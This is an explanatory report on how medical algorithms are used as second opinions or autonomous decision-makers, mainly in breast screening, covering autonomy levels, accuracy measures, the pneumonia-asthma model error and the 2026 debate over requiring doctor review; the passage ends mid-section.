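# Algorithms in Medicine: When to Use Them as a Second Opinion and When to Let Them Decide

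## The roles an algorithm can hold in a medical decision

Many medical decisions, from reading scans to renewing prescriptions, now involve machine-learning systems. A developer builds one by adjusting a program until its outputs match the known outcomes of a large set of past cases. The finished algorithm takes in a new patient's image, test results or notes and returns a score, a category or text.

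A hospital decides separately how to use that output. It can show the output to a doctor, who can ignore it. It can also act on the output directly, for example by giving a patient the all-clear without a doctor looking at the scan. An algorithm holds a *secondary role* when it informs or checks a decision that a clinician makes in every case. It holds a *primary role* when its output determines the decision, for all cases or for a defined group, without a clinician reviewing each one. *Promotion* means moving an algorithm from a secondary to a primary role for a stated task and group of patients. This report compares algorithms with the *established method*, which is the way people made the decision before the algorithm was introduced.

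Researchers have tried algorithms in almost every role in breast screening. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 to have a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, every three years. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes how two readers, who are radiologists or other trained specialists, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, further readers settle the case, which is called arbitration; some centres arbitrate every proposed recall. American programmes mostly use one reader, while other countries use two, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A second reading finds more cancers but doubles the work, and Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists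 at 30%.

### One mammogram, five roles

In the most cautious arrangement, two human readers reach their final decision before they see the algorithm's output. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on this arrangement, used with a program called Mia to screen 10,889 women in Aberdeen. When Mia suggested recalling a woman the readers had cleared, specialists looked at her mammogram again. They did this 1,345 times and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. An algorithm used this way cannot cancel a recall, so its errors lead to extra reading and some needless tests, but it also cannot save any labour.

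An algorithm can also advise while the radiologist is reading. According to Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, older programs only mark a region to look at, while newer ones also rate how suspicious the finding is. In both cases the radiologist decides. Unlike a check afterwards, advice on the screen can shape the radiologist's opinion as it forms, for better or worse, which is why de Vries and colleagues held Mia's output back.

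In breast screening, an algorithm can replace one of the two human readers, so that its score counts towards the decision. One radiologist reads the mammogram, the algorithm scores it, and a second radiologist or a panel settles any disagreement. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found this to be the most common design among the 13 studies they reviewed. The algorithm's role is still secondary because a radiologist looks at every mammogram, but a woman whom both clear now gets one human reading instead of two. Extra arbitration offsets some of the saved work. When Warren and colleagues tested a Google algorithm as the second reader on past mammograms from two London centres, the number of ordinary human readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated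 all recalls. A simpler variant drops arbitration and recalls any woman whom either the radiologist or the algorithm flags, which lets the algorithm overrule a radiologist's decision to clear her.

In *rule-out*, the algorithm takes on a primary role. It scores every mammogram, and the programme reports those below a chosen score as normal without anyone looking at them. Rule-out is attractive because about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, by Vara's figure. The studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading, mostly in simulations on old images. Some designs also recall the highest-scoring women automatically and leave the middle band to radiologists. In September, Vara (2026) announced the first European certification of a breast-screening product for rule-out. At least one radiologist still reads every examination that its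 software does not classify as clearly normal, and each country's guidelines determine whether a programme may use rule-out.

Researchers use the word "triage" both for rule-out and for something much milder, which causes confusion. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which the algorithm's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the algorithm's role was secondary.

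In the most autonomous role, the algorithm decides every case. Several mammography studies include such an arm as a technical benchmark, but Sossavi and colleagues left those arms out of their pooled results because they do not reflect clinical practice. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models this option and compares it with double reading and with a radiologist paired with an algorithm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, judges AI well supported as a second reader but finds that the evidence needed to replace the radiologist is still missing. It lists cancers that surface between screening rounds among the outcomes still awaited. MASAI has now reported on those cancers, but a radiologist read every mammogram, so the result adds little support for full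 replacement. Eye care is further along, and software has read retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease on its own since 2018.

### The same product in different roles

Whether an AI is "assistive" or "autonomous" depends on how it is used. Sossavi and colleagues' review includes five studies that used the same version of the same product, Transpara 1.7.0, in different roles. In Córdoba, the program displayed its findings to both radiologists. In MASAI, it determined how many radiologists read each examination. Researchers in southern Denmark simulated it as a replacement for the second reader, and a group in Malmö simulated it clearing about half of all examinations without a radiologist reading them. A group in the Danish capital region had it both clear and recall women automatically.

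Accuracy also depends on the algorithm's position. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* used 249,402 past mammograms to simulate one commercial algorithm in three positions, each time aiming to cut the reading by about half. Replacing the first reader left accuracy about the same but required more arbitration. Replacing the second reader lowered the share of cancers found by 1.58%. Replacing both readers for the lowest- and highest-risk cases raised that share by 1.33%. De Vries and colleagues worked out 17 workflows for Mia alone, with different balances of cancers found, women recalled and hours saved.

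An algorithm's role also applies only to certain patients. Vara's certificate covers organised screening and excludes women who come to a clinic with symptoms. Even within a screening programme, the software cannot handle every woman's examination. Mia did not read 1,260 examinations in Aberdeen, about one in ten, and the Google algorithm could not process examinations of women with breast implants. Those women still need two human readers, whatever role the programme gives the algorithm for everyone else.

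Regulators and journals already distinguish between the roles a test or algorithm can hold. The US Food and Drug Administration describes its class of detection aids as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" and not intended for triage, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, asks researchers to state the test's intended use and clinical role, because readers cannot interpret the accuracy figures without them. Evidence for one role therefore does not carry over to another. Vara's certificate, for example, is for reporting mammograms that no radiologist reads, but the German study Vara cites in support of it tested software that assisted radiologists in double reading, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

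One system can hold two roles, depending on the case. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose that the algorithm act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support the clinician on the rest. Handing a case to a clinician in this way is usually called *deferral*.

### A scale from A0 to A4

The split between secondary and primary roles is coarse, and it fits image reading better than it fits newer systems that write orders or message patients. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels. The table uses the paper's names for them, with screening examples added as illustrations.

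| Level | Name | What it could look like in breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software gathers a woman's earlier images and reports |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software marks a suspicious area and suggests a recall |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the recall letter and appointment; a radiologist approves them before they go out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software issues normal results for low-scoring mammograms, within fixed limits |
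| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software runs a woman's screening over several years and adjusts the tests and intervals as results come in |

Two boundaries matter more than the levels themselves. The first, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, separates A1 from A2. Below it, the system offers advice that someone else must turn into an order. At A2, the system prepares an action that is ready to run, but a person must give explicit, informed approval for that particular case before it does. The danger is that approving a finished order takes one click, while rejecting it takes thought. The second, the delegation boundary, separates A2 from A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. Promotion here means crossing the delegation boundary.

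Liu and Liu classify a task and an action together, within a specific workflow, so one product can be at A1 for one job and A3 for another. They also regard the higher levels as optional, and it may be right for a system to stay at A1 or A2. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the same point about its own scale, and adds that a highly capable system still has little authority if a clinician must approve each step. Both frameworks are proposals, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would give the same system the same level.

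Any scale based on formal authority has a harder problem, because a program that radiologists always obey would still count as A1. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that a recommendation can be advisory in name but carry great weight in practice if clinicians routinely defer to it or the institution makes it hard to deviate. Utah lawmakers have tried to address this. A draft the state posted on 24 November 2026 sorts clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider has made an affirmative decision. A directive system acts before the provider's review, under an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous system works without meaningful review,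 which the draft defines as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Clicking "approve" without looking at the output would not count as meaningful review under this definition.

### Counting what a test finds and misses

Choosing among these roles requires measures of accuracy, and the usual ones are easy to misread. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have breast cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98.5%.

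| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 149 | 209 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,771 | 9,791 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased people whom the test correctly flags, in this example 60 of 80, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears, here 9,771 of 9,920, or 98.5%, which leaves about 149 false alarms. These rates are realistic. In MASAI, ordinary double reading without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%.

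*Negative predictive value* is the share of people declared healthy who really are. Here it is 9,771 of 9,791, or 99.8%, but it is this high because the disease is rare. A programme that ignored the mammograms and told every woman she was healthy would be right for 9,920 of 10,000 women, or 99.2%. A much worse test, one that missed 40 of the 80 cancers at the same specificity, would still score 99.6%. When a disease is this rare, a negative predictive value above 99% is almost no evidence that an algorithm can reliably rule it out. It is more useful to know how many of the women it cleared had cancer.

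Of the 209 women recalled, 60 have cancer, so a recalled woman's chance of having cancer is about 29% (the *positive predictive value*). Studies also report the cancer detection rate, here 6 per 1,000 women screened. This measure is popular because researchers can calculate it within weeks, whereas the 20 missed cancers only come to light later. Some appear as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal screening result. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have their three years of follow-up, so they could report the extra cancers that Mia helped to find but not Mia's true sensitivity.

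All these measures depend on the *reference standard*, the method that researchers accept as the truth about who has the disease. In screening, it is usually a biopsy for women who had one and follow-up for the rest. The choice of standard can greatly change the results. Warren and colleagues counted as positive every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round, and two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48.0%. When only cancers found at the original screen were counted, the same readers had a sensitivity of 92.6%. Before arbitration it was 100%, because a cancer was counted only if one of the readers had flagged it. Such a standard leaves out any cancer that an algorithm finds and the humans miss. Under the 39-month standard, the negative predictive value was 99.1% even though the readers missed more than half of the cancers.

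Most algorithms return a score, and the *decision threshold* is the score at which a programme starts to act. Lowering it finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. Mia came with four preset thresholds. Recalls rose by 11.3% at the threshold de Vries and colleagues used for the extra check. A stricter threshold would have raised recalls by 9.3% but missed one of the 11 additional cancers. An algorithm may need two thresholds, a low one for clearing women and a high one for recalling them.

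*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In an example from *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, if a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of residual tumour, about 20 in every 100 of them should have it. The area under the curve (AUC), the most quoted summary of an algorithm's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It depends only on ranking, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but a rule such as "clear everyone below 1 in 1,000" would then clear women whose real risk is up to twice that. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers the diagnosis of appendicitis in children, warns that a badly calibrated model can do harm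 even when its ranking looks excellent.

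## Choosing the starting role: the case for secondary first, and the case against

A hospital that buys an algorithm has to choose its role at the start, usually before anyone knows how well it works on the hospital's own patients. Doctors' organisations mostly want it to start in a secondary role and stay there. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that software should assist a physician's judgement, and the American College of Physicians (ACP) wants AI to complement clinicians' reasoning, not replace it, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In August 2026, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* criticised both positions, arguing that requiring a doctor's involvement may soon make care worse.

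The argument for a secondary start has four premises:

1. The established method's errors are known.
2. A new system's errors are not known, and one fault may repeat across thousands of patients.
3. A secondary role limits the harm while evidence accumulates.
4. A wrong promotion may be hard to reverse.

If all four hold, a secondary start costs little and could prevent serious harm. None of them holds everywhere in medicine.

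### How well anyone knows doctors' errors

Organised screening comes closest to satisfying the first premise, because programmes follow people for years after screening them. This follow-up let researchers in MASAI measure the sensitivity of double reading at 73.8%, which provides a clear benchmark for an algorithm.

Ordinary diagnosis has no such figure. Ezekiel Emanuel, the bioethicist who led the *JAMA* essay, said of doctors' diagnostic errors in an interview with Southwick (2026), "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high." Emanuel and a co-author, Abe Baker-Butler, put the number of wrong diagnoses at about 12 million a year. They also cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were prescribed drugs that geriatricians list as inappropriate for them. Both figures come from their reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which he published in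 *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026).

Familiarity is a weak reason to keep a method, since a known error rate can still be high. Knowing the rate matters because without that baseline, nobody can tell whether letting an algorithm decide has improved care. Where the baseline is missing, using the algorithm in a secondary role first can help to supply it. In Aberdeen, for example, the extra check found 11 cancers that two human readers had cleared.

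### The pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

The best-known example of a hidden error comes from a US project of the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, built eight models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. The models used up to 46 facts recorded at admission, such as age, breathing rate and blood chemistry. About 11% of the patients died, but among the 30% whom each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% did. This looked like a good basis for sending people home.

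One method in the project, which produced rules that a person could read, learned from one dataset that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

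Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home, but only 5% die in intensive care. The records show only the 5% death rate, so a model trained on them treats asthma as protective. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that had kept their death rate low.

Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not expose the fault. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the asthma rule makes the model's predictions more accurate and improves its AUC. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They considered it unethical to check this by sending randomly chosen patients home, so they proposed a trial that would randomise clinicians instead. Some clinicians would have received the model's predictions while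 they decided where to treat each patient, which would have given the model a secondary role.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through hundreds of adjustable weights that are hard to interpret. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient. On the 14,199 patients in the study by Cooper and colleagues, the gap was only about 0.02, and they found no reliable difference in error rates. The team judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

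The team also knew ways to remove the asthma error from a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar errors they contained. Later work supported this worry. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable type of model to the data and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably because those patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, says the researchers now believe the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed these patterns at the time because the readable rules did not cover them.

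The case is strong evidence that a model can pass its tests and still have a dangerous fault. It is weaker evidence that a doctor's presence is the remedy, since the team would not use the neural networks even in a trial where doctors made the decisions. Patients were protected because people could inspect a model and someone asked how the patients in the records had been treated. Making a model readable does not have to make it less accurate. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' newer model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a less readable method.

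Data from outside the hospital also help. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) sorts patients into five classes by their risk of dying within 30 days. The rule's developers also started from 14,199 inpatients, but then checked it on 38,039 more and on a group of 2,287 that included people treated outside hospital. This last group gives some evidence of how the rule performs outside hospital, but the evidence is incomplete because doctors had chosen which patients to treat at home.

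The second premise also concerns scale. A doctor who wrongly believed that asthma was protective would endanger only their own patients, whereas a model installed in the 78 hospitals that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data would make the same mistake in all of them. But doctors share errors too, as the prescribing figures suggest, and retraining thousands of people takes longer than changing one weight in a model. Using the same model everywhere therefore makes an error more harmful until someone notices it but easier to fix afterwards, so the risk depends heavily on how quickly someone would notice.

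### What a secondary role protects against

A clinician who sees an algorithm's advice can limit the harm from its errors only by noticing them. A doctor would probably question a low-risk score for an asthmatic patient with pneumonia, because doctors were already sending such patients to intensive care, but could easily miss a subtler error. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians with access to partly flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those with access to fully accurate advice.

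An AI that is usually right is harder for clinicians to oversee. In an interview with Health Populi, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a physician responsible for catching an error when the AI was right the last 20 times. Oversight is a much stronger protection when it does not rely on a clinician resisting the AI's advice, as in Aberdeen, where the readers decided first.

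The third premise also assumes that useful evidence will accumulate, but it may not. Once doctors act on the algorithm's advice, they change the outcomes used to judge it. If they give intensive treatment to everyone the algorithm flags as high-risk, more of those patients survive and the algorithm seems to have overestimated their risk, which is the asthma problem again. Results from a secondary role also measure the doctor and the algorithm together, so they are poor evidence of how the algorithm would perform alone. Silent running, in which the algorithm processes real cases but nobody sees or acts on its output, avoids both problems, although the outcomes still reflect the treatment doctors chose.

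Promoting an algorithm is hard to reverse if the hospital has since lost the staff or skills to work without it. A screening programme that has let its second readers go cannot quickly hire them back in a country short of radiologists. Doctors' skills can also fade, and Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. The evidence of fading skills that the *JAMA* essay cites comes from endoscopists who used AI assistance during colonoscopies, which is a secondary role. Doctors therefore need regular practice without the software even when it starts in that role.

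If an algorithm is better than the doctors, waiting to let it decide also does lasting harm to some patients.

### Seventy years of formulas against experts

The case against relying on clinicians is much older than machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with a statistical formula's, on questions such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

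By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 comparisons and the pattern had held. In one of their examples, a simple rule used scores from a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis. The rule was right 70% of the time, while the human judges averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%. In an early test of an algorithm in a secondary role, researchers gave judges the rule's answer and let them use it as they wished. The judges improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

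The largest of these reviews, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and they remained more accurate when the clinicians were experienced. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in only 6% to 16%. In most of the rest, the two were about equal.

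Meehl allowed one important exception. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula, because a broken leg is a rare and decisive fact that the formula was not designed to include. But people who are free to make exceptions make too many, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who correct a formula are wrong more often than right. Overrides are therefore safest when limited to facts as plain and decisive as a broken leg.

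This research gives strong reason to doubt that doctors can improve on a good formula. But it mostly compares how well doctors and formulas predict from the same information, and the pneumonia model shows why predicting is different from deciding. A formula that treated asthma as protective could beat doctors at predicting deaths under existing care and still be dangerous if a hospital used it to choose who received that care.

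### The case against a compulsory doctor

The August 2026 essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* applies the same reasoning to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote it with Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

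An essay in Medical Economics sets out some of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians and cost 19.1% less per case, although the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also draws on simulated consultations with a Google system called AMIE. One result, however, came from real treatment. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

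The essay's more provocative claim is that supervision by doctors can do harm. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, but worsened them when the AI was better. Two proposed explanations are doctors' reluctance to accept algorithmic advice and the loss of the skills they would need to check it. A review of 52 clinical studies found only that doctor-AI teams did no better than AI alone. This suggests that doctors add nothing to accuracy, which is a weaker claim than that they do harm.

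Simple arithmetic shows how a checker can make things worse. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewing doctor corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases if a doctor corrects half of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct answers.

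| Algorithm's error rate | Errors without review | Errors left after correction | New errors from review | Total with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | about 100 | about 105 |

The same doctor prevents 410 errors in one case and adds about 95 in the other. The doctor breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 2%. Emanuel made this argument to Southwick using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, as in the bottom row.

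But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and they rarely are. If each error the doctor corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each error the doctor adds, review remains worthwhile until the algorithm's error rate falls to about 0.2%. The hospital also cannot use the formula until it knows *e*, the algorithm's error rate, for its own patients, and nobody knows that rate when a system is new. The essay's argument is therefore stronger against requiring a doctor's review forever than against requiring it at the start.

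Two of the four authors stand to gain if the argument succeeds. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds the essay's central claim entirely plausible and points out that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the essay because of who wrote it, but the interests are still a good reason to check how the authors chose their evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the authors set aside an 83-study meta-analysis, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have also replaced those in the essay's own evidence. Their greater capability helps the authors' forecast but does not make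 up for the lack of studies on real patients.

### The replies

Most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. For this reason, the cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven", and the paper lists the problem among its caveats. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment prevents tests in real clinics.

Wachter agrees with the essay that, given a curated set of facts, AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But Wachter questions how AI will perform before the facts are curated, since patients often do not know which details matter. In an Oxford study Wachter cites, AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received the clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were relaying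 someone else's symptoms, and that one of them changed "the worst headache of their life" to a "bad headache". They prefer a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients directly. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of the physicians who then saw the patients, even though the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. This is a good answer to the claim that AI needs curated facts, but the study compared recommendations, so it leaves open whether the patients would have fared better under the AI's.

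In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that better scores on measurable steps often fail to produce healthier patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI support tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it does not refute a claim about AI working alone. It does suggest that better performance on five separate tasks may not lead to better health for patients.

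Combining good AI agents also does not guarantee a good diagnostic system. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best available agent for each step was right 67.7% of the time, while a system whose agents were individually weaker but worked together better was right 77.4% of the time.

Other replies concern what doctors do besides diagnose and prescribe. Wachter compares the physician to a hotel doorman, whose value is easy to underestimate if the hotel thinks he only opens the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors make deadly mistakes. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians "have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. He defends the profession but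 gives no reason for a doctor to check every test. If anything, he concedes that some tests could run without one.

Responsibility is a better argument for keeping doctors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports on an article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result, however accurate the software becomes. Their approach would keep a clinician in charge of treatment decisions without requiring one to read every scan.

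Landi (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that McKinsey estimated AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Neither claim shows whether a doctor should review the AI's output.

### When each argument holds

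The harm a single error can do matters more than average accuracy. *Beyond autonomy* argues for AI as a teammate of clinicians but accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal chest X-rays. It rejects autonomy for complicated diagnoses and treatment decisions, where one mistake can do great harm and the right answer may depend on what the patient wants.

Insulin adjustment suits an early primary role because errors show up quickly and can be corrected. A bad dose can be dangerous, but blood sugar readings reveal the problem within days, and the next dose can correct it if the system has firm limits on how much it may change the dose. This quick feedback also lets a hospital measure the algorithm's error rate before many patients are harmed. When an algorithm wrongly clears a mammogram, there is no such feedback. In Britain the next screen is three years away, and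 by then the cancer may have spread.

The choice depends just as much on the care patients would get without the algorithm. Hospitals already sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, and this worked so well that a model trained on the outcomes rated them as low risk. A hospital with an effective method like this has a lot to lose by letting an algorithm decide too soon. Where patients wait months for a specialist or never see one, the fair comparison is with late care or none, and an algorithm with a moderate error rate may still be an improvement. Requiring a doctor's involvement can then mean that nobody gets the service.

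These conditions can conflict. In breast screening, the established method is good and feedback is slow, which favours a secondary start, but a shortage of readers makes it hard to keep two people on every mammogram. On this task, the *JAMA* article is closer to its critics' position than its title suggests. According to epocrates, it makes an exception for radiology, where humans and AI are expected to work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

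## Checking that clinicians decide better with the algorithm's advice

Using an algorithm only as a second opinion limits the harm it can do, but the algorithm helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions with its advice than without it. Clinicians may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and testing the algorithm on its own doesn't show whether they do. In American breast screening, most radiologists were using one kind of software before anyone had established whether it helped them.

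### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998. This older kind of program only marks suspicious spots for the radiologist. The promising early studies used test sets, which are collections of past mammograms in which cancer is far more common than in ordinary screening.

A typical example is *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* (2003), in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared after a normal screen. With the software, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. Because a quarter of the women in this set had cancer, that is only about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Among 10,000 screened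 women of whom 80 have cancer, the same changes would mean about eight more cancers found and nearly 700 more false alarms.

American radiologists used computer-aided detection software on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Use rose after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

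Early results from ordinary practice were poor. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three states introduced the same product. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so chance could easily explain the difference. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after.

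Lehman and colleagues addressed two fair objections to this result, that the radiologists were still learning to use the software and that many mammograms of the time were on film. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software against 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Radiologists did detect ductal carcinoma in situ more often with the software, but this early form of cancer, confined to the milk ducts, usually grows slowly and may never threaten the woman's life.

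More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup and because radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult mammograms. But the software could plausibly have caused the drop. In an earlier experiment they cite, radiologists were less likely to act on a visible cancer if the software had left it unmarked.

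The number of false marks also made the software hard to use well. Even if it raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to benefit from that one correct mark.

By 2015 the software was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, wrote a commentary on the new results, published in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

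A British trial of 31,057 women gave a more favourable result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compares one reader using the software with the usual two readers. The single reader found about as many cancers and recalled slightly more women. This supports using the software in place of a second reader, but it does not show that the software improved the first reader's performance, which was the benefit American insurers were paying for.

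Today's algorithms are far more accurate than these programs, so the old results do not predict how the new algorithms will perform. But the old results do show that an algorithm can do well on a test set, gain regulatory approval and be widely used before there is any evidence that it benefits patients.

### How much of a good algorithm's accuracy reaches the patient

A simple example shows how advice can fall short even when the doctor and the algorithm are both good. The example counts only cancers and ignores false alarms.

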